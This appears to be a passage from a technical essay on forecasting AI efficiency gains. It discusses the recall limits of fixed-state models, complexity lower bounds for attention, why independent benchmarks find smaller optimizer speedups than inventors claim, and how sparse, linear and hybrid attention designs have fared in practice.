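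Fixed-state models often fail at recall even when their state has far more bits than the information requires. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 300 random letters, which contain only about 1,400 bits. Transformers learned the task from one-hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model needed.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much such a state can hold. They gave small models a list of random key–value pairs and then asked for the values. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. At 16 bits per number, each pair used 512 bits of memory for a value that needs 12, so the practical limit is far stricter than the one from counting bits. With a larger vocabulary, the models recalled one pair per 36 numbers. At that rate, a single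 layer of their language models would hold about 3,600 pairs. A layer of that size, trained directly on the task, recalled 3,442 pairs out of 4,096.

Their language models, trained in the usual way on web text, used this capacity much less. When a rare pair of tokens appeared for the second time in a text, their loss on the pair's second token was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than with ordinary attention. On all other tokens, the difference was at most 0.04. Such repeats make up only 1.7% of tokens, so ordinary training may do little to teach a model recall. For the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto then repeated sentences within the text and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helps predict. This closed the gap on long-distance repeats with a normally trained model that used ordinary attention, but made general prediction slightly worse.

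Boesch and Wee (2026) found an even larger effect in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*. Their model retrieved four pairs hidden among distractors with an accuracy of only 0.021, but the same architecture reached 1.000 after training that increased the distance step by step. A failed recall test is therefore weak evidence of a limit on capacity. But no training will fix the failure if the task needs more facts than the state can hold, and a forecaster can estimate that limit from the size of the state.

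*KDA+* (2026) lists three responses to the limit: a larger state, a state that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and an external memory. A larger state raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A state that grows logarithmically gains the same amount of memory each time the text doubles, so it also becomes too small eventually. An external memory can avoid the limit only if it grows with the text, and then the total memory is no longer fixed.

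### How fast can anyone compute attention?

*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves that, if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true, no algorithm can compute attention for all inputs in much less than quadratic time, which is the time needed to compare every pair of tokens.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is about problems with m true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that must all hold, each involving at most k variables. Trying every combination of values takes about 2ᵐ steps. According to SETH, no algorithm does substantially better for every k. More precisely, for any ε above zero, there is some k at which no algorithm solves all the problems in 2^((1−ε)m) steps. Nobody has proved SETH, and a proof would also settle P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in mathematics.

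The link to attention takes three steps:

1. Divide the switches into two halves and list all 2^(m/2) settings of each half. For each setting, write a row of zeros and ones that marks the conditions it leaves unmet. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some row from the first list and some row from the second have no 1 in the same place.
2. With N = 2^(m/2) rows in each list, comparing every pair takes about N² = 2ᵐ steps. A method that took N^1.9 steps would solve the puzzle in 2^(0.95m), which SETH forbids.
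3. Turn one list into queries and the other into keys, and scale the scores so that one match outweighs all the other pairs. The output of attention then reveals whether a match exists, so a fast way to compute attention would also be a fast way to solve the puzzles.

The proof limits how computation grows with length, but it allows large constant savings. A method that did a thousandth of the work at every length would still be quadratic, so it would not contradict the proof. Even a subquadratic method may save almost nothing. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose time grows as n^(2−1/d), where d is now the fixed number of entries in each key. With 64 entries and a million tokens, it reduces computation by a factor of about 1.24, before counting smaller terms that could cancel the saving.

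Language models don't need exact attention, so an approximation might be enough. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that approximates attention very accurately in almost linear time, as long as the numbers in the queries and keys stay small. But small numbers make the attention weights nearly equal, so the model hardly favors any token over another.

Outside that case, *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that holds under SETH. If values lie between 0 and 1, always answering one half gives an error of at most one half, and no truly subquadratic method can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs. A similar limit applies to answering one query at a time, even if the method can process the stored keys and values beforehand. Sparse attention is also limited, because no fast method can always find the important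 tokens, even when a single token receives most of the attention.

These proofs concern the worst case, including inputs built to encode a hard puzzle, so a claim of fast attention that is exact for every input is very unlikely to be true. Approximation can still work on ordinary text, where the tokens that matter may be easy to find, for instance because they are recent or because similar keys lie close together. If a claim covers only typical text, mathematics can't settle it, and testers should include unusual inputs.

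Designs that replace attention don't have to reproduce its output, so *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) considers a task instead, finding the most similar pair in a large set of documents. If SETH holds, no subquadratic model of any design can do this in every case once the set is large enough. A single attention unit with simple layers around it can detect whether any pair exceeds a given similarity. A model that normally needs less computation could solve the task by running for longer, but it would lose its saving there. Few everyday requests require comparing every document with every other, so this result alone doesn't rule out a large saving on ordinary work.

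### How much room is left?

None of these limits sets a minimum for the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as willing to bet on another architecture with as big a gain as transformers brought over LSTMs. The essay supports him partly with the lower bounds on attention. But these bounds are a poor argument for a more efficient successor, because they apply to any method that produces the same output, and Alman and Yu's result applies to every design.

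A better argument is that people learn to speak and reason from far fewer words than a language model is trained on, so a system that needs much less text is physically possible. But this argument only concerns training data, and using less data doesn't necessarily save compute, as the fictional Heron example showed. Children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution, so counting words leaves out much of what they learn from. A method that works in a brain might also run slowly on existing chips.

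Energy comparisons between a brain and a language model should account for the many people a data centre serves at once. Verdict compares the brain's 20 watts with the millions of watts that data centres may use for a language model. Google reported that a median Gemini prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, which would run a brain for 43 seconds, less time than most people need to write a page. A brain uses about 3.5 MWh in twenty years, a twelfth of the training energy of the ordinary model in the Heron example. Leading models take far more energy to train, so there may be much more room for savings in training than in use.

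Someone can believe in a large future gain and still expect little from improvements to today's methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows. It also predicts a different kind of AI that would need very little compute, but doesn't demonstrate one.

Human learning should therefore make a forecaster more confident that a much better method exists, but it is weak evidence that a particular company has found it. If a forecaster who was already 80% sure that such a method exists becomes certain, the probability of a particular claim should rise by a factor of at most 1.25. Human learning also doesn't help predict when a method will be found. Children learned from just as few words in 1990, but nobody could have worked out from this that the transformer would arrive in 2017.

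## Why do reported speedups shrink when others measure them?

Independent researchers who run matched comparisons usually find smaller gains than the inventors reported. The best-tested case is the optimizer, the rule that turns the errors on each batch of text into adjustments to the parameters. AdamW, the usual choice, scales each parameter's adjustment separately, based on the size of its recent corrections. Several newer optimizers treat each layer's table of parameters as a whole. One of these, Muon, rescales the adjustment to be about equally strong in every direction, so that a few strong directions don't dominate.

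### Ten claims and one benchmark

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, list ten speedups over AdamW that the inventors of other optimizers had claimed. Nine were between 2x and 3x, and the other was 1.4x. They tested AdamW against ten other optimizers, five of them from that list, on models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of training text ranged from one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

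Most of the work went into tuning, which had three phases:

1. On six combinations of small models and amounts of text, they started from settings like those the inventors had published. They varied one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped.
2. Some settings had a best value that shifted with the size of the model or the amount of text. They tuned only these on six further combinations.
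3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the formula's settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

One comparison of optimizers calculated each rival's speedup over AdamW from the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same final loss. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, all worked on whole matrices of parameters, and their advantage shrank to about 1.1x in models with 1.2 billion parameters.

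That last figure is close to the limit of what the experiment can detect. With eight times the usual amount of training text, AdamW finished at a loss of 2.752 and Muon at 2.748. NAdamW, an older variant of AdamW, reached 2.749. If a difference of 0.003 is too small to count when tuning, Muon's true gain over AdamW could be anything from 1.0x to 1.2x. AdamW's average score on ten benchmarks was slightly higher than Muon's.

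Wen and colleagues also extrapolate that Muon will fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but the evidence for this is weak. At 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, their two fitted formulas give Muon a loss only about 0.002 higher than AdamW's, which is less than the fits' typical errors of 0.003 and 0.005.

They also looked for the reasons why the original papers had reported more:

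| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2x | poorly shuffled training text, which made high learning rates unstable for AdamW |
| MARS, Cautious, FOCUS, Block-wise Adam | 2x | a similar AdamW baseline with a low learning rate |
| Muon | 2x | a low learning rate for AdamW, and some comparisons of unfinished runs |
| SWAN, DION | 2x to 3x | less training text than usual for the model's size |
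| SPlus | 2x | a learning rate that stayed constant throughout training |
| SOAP | 1.4x | little to explain, since the re-test gave 1.2x to 1.3x at similar sizes |

SOAP's inventors had run a separate search for AdamW's best settings, and their claim came closest to the re-test.

### Why two careful benchmarks disagree

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and got a different ranking from Wen and colleagues. At their largest model size, 720 million parameters, the two best optimizers were MARS and AdEMAMix, which Wen and colleagues didn't test. Muon did worse than MARS, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues found.

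Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size. On their smallest models, they used at least 400,000 tokens per batch, while Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with about 16,000 or 131,000. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change. MARS and AdEMAMix smooth out that noise, so they should help most when batches are small.

This explanation fits the results for AdEMAMix better than those for MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as batches grew. The explanation also fits badly with their 720-million-parameter runs, where MARS still did well with batches of a million tokens. For those runs, Wen and colleagues suggest tuning as the cause instead. In their own tests, learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best for models of similar size, whereas Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to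 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues had also given Muon a separate learning rate for the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers.

Neither team was careless, and both found AdamW hard to beat by much. But when the real differences are 1.1x to 1.4x, the choice of batch size or learning rate can change which method ranks first.

A third test measures hours instead of tokens. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports new results from AlgoPerf, a public benchmark with nine tasks, including language modelling, translation, speech recognition and image classification. Each of the 13 entries had to reach a set quality on identical chips, and batch size was the only training setting it could change between tasks.

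Schedule-Free AdamW, a version of AdamW that needs no planned reduction of the learning rate, came first. The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix, but it phased in its special feature over 500,000 steps and the tasks last at most about 113,000, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the feature came twelfth, and the better of two Muon entries came sixth.

Kasimbeg and colleagues then tried 100 settings each for Muon and NAdamW. Muon's average speed score was about 1.3 times NAdamW's with the best setting for each task, but about 6% lower than NAdamW's with the best single setting for all nine tasks. Whether Muon is faster therefore depends on how much tuning its user can do.

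### Where the missing gain goes

The biggest cause in these studies is a weak baseline. Seven papers, one of them by Wen, took AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in this recipe made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, which alone could account for a claimed 2x gain.

The newest research has the same problem. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-tests scaled weight decay, a refinement to Muon that varies how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero. At small scale, about 90% of the reported advantage disappeared once ordinary Muon was tuned equally carefully. The rest seems real, and its share of the reported advantage grew from about 10% to 21% as the models became eight times larger.

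Comparing methods partway through training can reverse the order they would have at the end. While the learning rate is high, each step overshoots a little, which raises the loss. Lowering it removes much of the overshoot, and some methods gain more from this than others. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the learning rate fell. Some settings also lower the loss quickly at first and then stop helping.

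Small experiments can mislead because a method may fix a problem that matters less in larger models or longer runs. In the benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, many optimizers beat AdamW when models with 124 million parameters trained on 1 or 2 billion tokens, but AdamW narrowed the gap to several of them in longer runs. Long runs are expensive, so inventors have a reason to stop early. Training the benchmark's 2,900 models took roughly 30,000 hours of chip time, even though the largest was tiny by commercial standards.

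A gain measured in tokens can disappear when it is measured in time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, by training language models with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters on a single chip. Muon's average loss over the run was 3% to 4% lower than AdamW's when both trained on the same amount of text. But AdamW's was 3% to 7% lower when both trained for the same time, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of its training time.

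This penalty should be much smaller in large training runs. By Kasimbeg and colleagues' count, Muon's five rounds of calculation take about 15m³ multiply-and-add steps per batch for a square table of parameters with m rows. Each step is two FLOPs, so the total is 30m³ FLOPs. Ordinary training takes 6m² FLOPs per token, so with T tokens per batch, Muon increases the work by a fraction of about 5m/T. For the larger model that Akhtar and colleagues tested, with a width of 384 and 4,096 tokens per batch, this comes to 47%. The measured penalty was higher, probably because such small calculations leave much of the chip idle. With a width of 8,192 and 4 million tokens per batch, the extra work is about 1%.

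Still, a larger model doesn't guarantee a saving in time, because large runs also have to move data between chips. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time at every size. Wen and colleagues count tokens rather than time because, they argue, good code can keep the extra time per step below 10%, but an overhead of 10% would cancel their 1.1x gain.

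The measured speedup depends on the choice of task too. On AlgoPerf's language task, the working version of AdEMAMix needed 27% of the time allowed, compared with 38% for the baseline. A paper that tested only this task could truthfully report a 1.4x speedup, even though the method came twelfth overall. Results also depend on the quality required. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, Muon rose from sixth place to first. For new kinds of attention, the length of the text can matter more than the task or the required quality.

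Even a test on the right task may use the wrong measure. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Once the original training had used enough text, models first trained with AdamW outperformed those first trained with Muon, and larger models reached this point at a lower ratio of tokens to parameters.

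Selection can inflate a result even when every comparison is fair. If researchers train a model several times and report the best run, the result includes luck that a re-test is unlikely to repeat. The same happens across a whole field when groups publish only their successes. Suppose 100 groups each test a method with no real gain, and chance errors in their measurements have a standard deviation of about 15% of compute. The luckiest group will on average measure a gain of about 1.4x, and if only that group publishes, readers will see only the false gain. None of these benchmarks measures how much selection contributed to the published claims.

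### Earlier re-tests

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig found the same pattern in 2021, before the current optimizers existed. According to Wen and colleagues, the 2021 comparison showed that the best optimizer depended on the problem and that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups. Kaddour and colleagues (2023) tested Sophia and other ways to speed up training. They also saw rankings flip as the learning rate fell, and found that a properly tuned AdamW remained competitive.

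The best-known re-test of architectures is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), which rebuilt many published changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that did help were small or came from people who had worked with that codebase. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale.

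Later matched tests have found some real gains from changing the architecture. For example, Chen and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.30x to 1.55x for a transformer that adds layers during training. That is well below most of the optimizer claims.

### When the re-test is unfair to the new method

An independent tester can also get the new method's settings wrong. Qiu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that this explains many disappointing results. Tuning a large model thoroughly takes too much compute, so researchers tune a small one and use a rule to adjust the settings as the model grows. A rule that works for the AdamW optimizer may give poor settings for Muon.

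Qiu and colleagues derived separate rules for each optimizer and tested them on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW across these sizes. Muon's gain at the largest size fell below 1.1x when they used a rule that works well for AdamW. A tester who used this rule would have concluded that Muon's advantage disappears with scale.

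Part of the disagreement with Wen and colleagues comes from the length of training. They measured their 1.1x speedup after training on eight times the usual amount of text, while Qiu and colleagues used the usual amount. At the usual amount, Wen and colleagues measured losses of 2.905 for AdamW and 2.886 for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, which works out to a speedup of a little under 1.2x. They list 20 AdamW runs for this case and only two Muon runs, so better settings for Muon might close some of the remaining gap.

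These are the main estimates of Muon's gain over AdamW in language models. They leave out the cost of Muon's own calculations:

| Who measured it | Parameters | Gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, an early adopter | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | 2x |
| Essential AI, as Wen and colleagues report | not given | 1.1x to 1.2x |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | 1.4x, falling to 1.1x |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | about 1.4x |

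Improved versions of Muon may do better. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a speedup of about 1.1x for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 1.2x to 1.3x for a variant called MuonH, whose gain grows in longer runs. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. AdamW would need about 2.2 times as much text to make up that difference, according to the formula that Wen and colleagues fitted. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from smaller models and different data. Both 8-billion-parameter runs also used hand-picked settings, so a weak baseline could explain some of the gap.

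Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. This shows that Muon works at that size and that a company with a lot of money at stake expected it to help. We still can't infer the size of the gain, because measuring it would require a second Kimi K2, trained just as carefully with AdamW.

### How large a discount?

For an optimizer with a claimed speedup of about 2x, the evidence suggests an actual speedup of 1.1x to 1.4x in models of up to about a billion parameters, or 10% to 40% of the claimed extra speed. The gain should shrink less if the inventors tuned AdamW separately. SOAP kept between half and three-quarters of its extra speed at sizes like those its inventors had tested. These figures come from only a few optimizers, and the studies disagree about whether the gain shrinks further in larger models.

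It isn't obvious how to apply this discount to a 100x claim. Dividing by the same factor as for the 2x claims gives 55x to 70x. Keeping 10% to 40% of the extra speed gives 11x to 41x. Applying the discount to the logarithm of the gain, which is natural when gains multiply, gives 2x to 9x. All three rules fit the optimizer results equally well, because none of the ten claims was above 3x.

The causes of a false 100x claim are also likely to be different from those of a smaller one. Retuning the learning rate made a difference of up to 2x for AdamW, and the dropout setting made a difference of roughly 8x for the small LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Errors like these can create a false 2x gain, but they would leave much of a 100x gain unexplained. Luck would explain even less, since with chance errors of 15%, a false tenfold gain would need an error of more than 16 standard deviations.

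A false 100x claim more often comes from a larger mismatch, such as measuring one component instead of the whole model, choosing a task that almost no one else has, or extending a curve far beyond the experiments. Correcting such a mismatch can remove nearly all of the gain, while a 100x claim without one might keep most of it, so an average discount would fit neither case well. The effect of scale is also uncertain. Most of the optimizer gains shrank or stayed level as models grew, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increased.

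## Did the proposed replacements for attention bring the gains they promised?

Since at least 2019, researchers have tried to reduce the computation that attention requires, so these claims have a longer record than those about optimizers. Some of the methods now cut the computation for a million-token text by more than 10x, but they save almost nothing on texts of a few thousand tokens. No published design has replaced the transformer. Models made only of layers that need less computation had trouble finding exact details in long texts, so laboratories have built the most useful ideas from rival designs into the transformer.

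### How each method saves work

Linear attention keeps its running total of key–value products in a table S of fixed size, and the later versions differ mainly in how they make room in it. *Lightning Attention*, which the Chinese company MiniMax used, shrinks the whole table slightly before each addition. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives a rule equivalent to

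S ← γS + k vᵀ

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.999, an entry keeps 37% of its strength after 1,000 tokens and almost none after 10,000. Gated versions calculate γ afresh for each token, so the network can preserve its table while it reads filler.

Gated DeltaNet, which the Qwen team at Alibaba uses, also looks up what the table already returns for a key and adds only the difference between that and the new value. If the table returns 5 for a key that should now return 7, plain linear attention adds 7 and later returns 12, whereas Gated DeltaNet adds 2 and returns 7. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from Moonshot AI, gives each row of the table its own rate of fading. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. With the floor of 1.9, loss of 3.0 and exponent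 of 0.05 used earlier, getting the same reduction without KDA would take about 1.4x as much compute.

State-space models come from a different branch of mathematics and end up with a similar running summary, h. At each token x,

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, yₜ = C hₜ

If A, B and C never change, the output is CB·xₜ + CAB·xₜ₋₁ + CA²B·xₜ₋₂ and so on. The weight on each earlier token depends only on how far back it is, so a chip can calculate all the outputs for a training text at once. Hyena, a design from early 2023, drops the recurrence and uses a small network to produce the weights directly. A model can't use weights that depend only on distance to pick out a name and skip the words around it.

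*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) lets B, C and the rate of fading depend on the current token, which rules out the shortcut of calculating everything with one set of weights. Gu and Dao instead wrote a program that keeps the running summary in the chip's fastest memory, and it ran up to three times as fast as earlier methods.

Sparse attention keeps every key and value but reads only a few of them. The simplest kind is a sliding window, in which each token draws on only the last few hundred or thousand tokens. Newer kinds choose by content. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe one that works like this:

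1. A small extra component, the indexer, gives every earlier token a rough relevance score.
2. The network divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens, rates each block by its highest-scoring token and keeps 16 blocks, always including the current one.
3. Ordinary attention runs over those 2,048 tokens at most.

Step 3 costs the same per token however long the text is. Step 1 doesn't, because the indexer still scores everything.

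Hybrids combine a few layers of full attention with many layers that need less computation. With three of these lighter layers to each full one, the computation for comparing tokens and the cache of keys and values can each shrink by at most 4x. With seven to one, the limit is 8x. The chief technology officer of Subquadratic, the company behind SubQ, calls this "a scalar benefit" in an interview that SoylentNews (2026) reposted, meaning that it doesn't grow with the length of the text. The position of the full layers also matters. In models with a billion parameters, *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) got the best results with these layers in the middle of the network.

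### The claims of 2023 and what they left out

*Retentive Network* (2023) presented RetNet, a design that can run either in parallel or as a recurrence, as "an ideal successor to Transformers". The paper claimed competitive quality and faster inference with less memory. Five months later, Gu and Dao wrote that earlier designs of this kind had fallen short of attention on language. They called Mamba the first linear-time model that truly matched transformers, which would mean that RetNet had not.

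The Mamba paper made the more specific claim that Mamba generated tokens five times as fast as a transformer of similar size, and that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice as large. The size comparison used Pythia, an existing family of open transformers. The scaling curves comparing Mamba with transformers trained using a stronger, more modern recipe went up to only 1 billion parameters. The paper also reports improvements on real data up to a million steps long, but for audio and DNA, not text.

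The original tests did not cover exact recall in long texts. Within months, Jelassi and colleagues showed that fixed-state models copy poorly, and practitioners ran into related problems. IBM's *Hybrid thinking* describes Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 as weaker at few-shot reasoning, which means working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. IBM therefore mixed Mamba-2 layers with occasional attention layers in its Granite 4.0 models. It reports memory savings of up to 70%, or 3.3x, but makes no claim about training. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models also combine Mamba and transformer layers.

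A good score on loss can hide the weakness. The London startup Prefrontal AI and ETH Zurich trained small hybrids from scratch to test their own method, Latent Sparse Attention. Each model had about 500 million parameters, with one attention layer in every four, and only the kind of attention differed. 机器之心's *千万token下，比DeepSeek式稀疏注意力再快22倍* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives these results, where RULER is a set of retrieval tests on long texts:

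| Attention layers | Loss | RULER at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.085 | 34.7 |
| Latent Sparse Attention | 1.085 | 32.2 |
| PISA, another sparse method | 1.100 | 14.6 |
| NSA, an earlier DeepSeek method | 1.117 | 19.2 |

PISA has a lower loss than NSA but worse recall. Its loss is only 0.015 higher than full attention's, yet its recall score is less than half as high. The inventors ran this test themselves on one small model, and they had more reason to tune their own method than to tune its rivals. Still, a forecaster who saw only the losses would have judged all four methods to be close.

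### MiniMax changes its mind twice

MiniMax tried linear attention at a scale few others had attempted, and published its reasons for giving it up. *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026) recounts the history. In late 2023, the researcher Zhong Yiran had tested linear attention on models with up to 15 billion parameters and wanted a company to try it at hundreds of billions. He put the chance of success near 99%, while MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, put it at about half. Yan went ahead, although the project would take more than 80% of the company's research and development resources.

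A purely linear model with about 15 billion parameters came close to a transformer, but larger ones had trouble retrieving details from long texts. The purely linear plan failed, and after some 3,700 small training experiments MiniMax settled on a hybrid with one full-attention layer after every seven Lightning Attention layers. It released the hybrid as MiniMax-01 in January 2025, with 456 billion parameters and the ability to read 4 million tokens. Neither man's estimate specified what would count as success, so the outcome can't settle who was right. The person who knew the method best was also the more confident, which is a reason to discount the odds inventors give their own methods.

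Then, in October 2025, MiniMax released M2 with full attention in all 62 layers. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the day, which were mostly short. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where a model must chain several facts together. The team built a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until the gap seemed to close. But Sun could not know whether the test would still track real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses nobody had thought to test for.

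This problem comes from measurement more than from architecture, and it applies to any matched baseline. Sun adds that experimenters need more compute to detect a difference on harder tasks.

MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2, taking partly trained models with full attention and converting some of the attention to windows. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares the two versions:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
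|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating a language learned from the prompt (MTOB, one direction) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing software bugs, after fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Retail customer service, after fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Telecom customer service, after fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |

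These figures don't measure Lightning Attention, so MiniMax's case against its old hybrid depends on Sun's description. The conversion may also have put the sliding windows at a disadvantage. Sun explains that a model learns early in training how to look things up far back in a text, and that further training hardly changes these patterns. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, reports that hybrids with sliding windows match or beat full attention once each attention unit can learn to put little weight on any token. Sun denies that the lack of this ability was MiniMax's problem, and both laboratories may be right about their own models.

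Other researchers kept working on linear attention after M2. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025) worried that hybrids, which his team was betting on, might be a dead end. By the next day, he had updated the article to cover Kimi Linear, Moonshot's new hybrid. Moonshot published this linear-attention design within a week of another laboratory explaining why it had abandoned its own.

MiniMax dropped full attention again in June 2026, choosing the block-based sparse attention described above for M3. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 57 of the model's 60 layers use it. According to 李, the company switched because of agents, programs that work through a task in dozens of steps and have to read a growing history of search results, code and error messages. Full attention had been a safe choice, but it needed much more computation for these long histories.

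### What DeepSeek's sparse attention did to prices

DeepSeek offers something close to a matched comparison in a commercial product. In September 2025, it added DeepSeek Sparse Attention to its model V3.1-Terminus and released the result as V3.2-Exp. It cut prices by more than 50% the same day and kept the old model online for a few weeks so that customers could compare the two (DeepSeek, 2025). The Decoder reported cuts of 50% to 75%, which means buyers got 2x to 4x as much for the same money.

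Quality barely changed between the two versions. Both scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The new version scored lower on a hard mathematics contest (83.6 against 86.1) and higher on a web-browsing test (40.1 against 38.5). The Decoder notes that the gaps disappear when the models use similar numbers of tokens. Few of these tests require exact recall from a very long text, which is where MiniMax had found that quality suffered.

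The price cut may not reflect an equal fall in cost, since DeepSeek could have accepted a lower margin to win customers. The cut is also modest compared with the usual trend. If the price of a given level of performance falls by 5x to 10x a year, as *The Price of Progress* found, it halves in four or five months.

DeepSeek-V4, the next generation, saved more on long texts by merging the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into summaries. Some layers read only a selection of these summaries, while others merge many more tokens into each summary and read them all. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a million tokens the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of V3.2's FLOPs per token and 10% of its cache. That is a saving of 3.7x in computation and 10x in cache memory, on top of whatever V3.2 had already saved. Some of the saving comes from storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits. The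 smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's FLOPs per token, but it also activates far fewer parameters, so not all of that tenfold reduction is due to attention.

### Short texts and long ones

The saving from MiniMax's method depends heavily on the length of the text. Lai and colleagues report 28.4 times less attention compute at a million tokens. Under the published formula, full attention takes 2HDN² FLOPs for a text of N tokens, with H attention units of D numbers each. Reading 2,048 selected tokens takes 4HDN × 2,048, which would be a 256x saving at 1,048,576 tokens if the indexer, which selects those tokens, took no compute. The reported 28.4x implies that the indexer takes 1/32 as much compute as full attention, since 1/32 + 1/256 = 1/28.4. The indexer therefore accounts for eight-ninths of the remaining computation, and the saving on attention could not exceed 32x however long the text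 was.

To estimate the saving for a whole model, take M2's dimensions, which are 62 layers, 48 attention units in each and 9.8 billion active parameters per token. Assume that each unit works with 128 numbers, a common size, and that every layer switches from full to sparse attention:

| Tokens in the prompt | Saving on attention | Saving on the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.9x | 1.1x |
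| 32,000 | 6.4x | 1.9x |
| 128,000 | 16x | 4.6x |
| 1 million | 28x | 17x |

Because M2 activates so few of its parameters, attention takes as much computation as the rest of the network at about 26,000 tokens, compared with about 98,000 in the wide model considered earlier. As developers reduce the computation in the rest of the network, attention takes up a larger share of the total, and the same method saves proportionally more.

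The estimate of 17x at a million tokens is close to MiniMax's own figure. According to 李, the company says M3 needs about a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token at that length. Lai and colleagues report smaller gains in measured time, with speedups of 14.2x for reading a prompt and 7.6x for writing at a million tokens on Nvidia's H800 chips.

At 10 million tokens, the indexer takes 98% of the time that one sparse-attention layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, needs to read the prompt. Latent Sparse Attention reduces this work by grouping keys with similar content into a tree, so that each query is compared with a few branches instead of every key. It made that layer 22.7 times as fast. The wait for the model's first token fell from about 7.5 minutes to 3.4, a 2.2x speedup, because the other parts of the model took as long as before. On Qwen3.8-27B,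 whose attention layers attend to every token, one layer ran 72.4 times as fast and the whole model 9.2 times as fast. At a million tokens, the speedup for the GLM layer was 3.5x.

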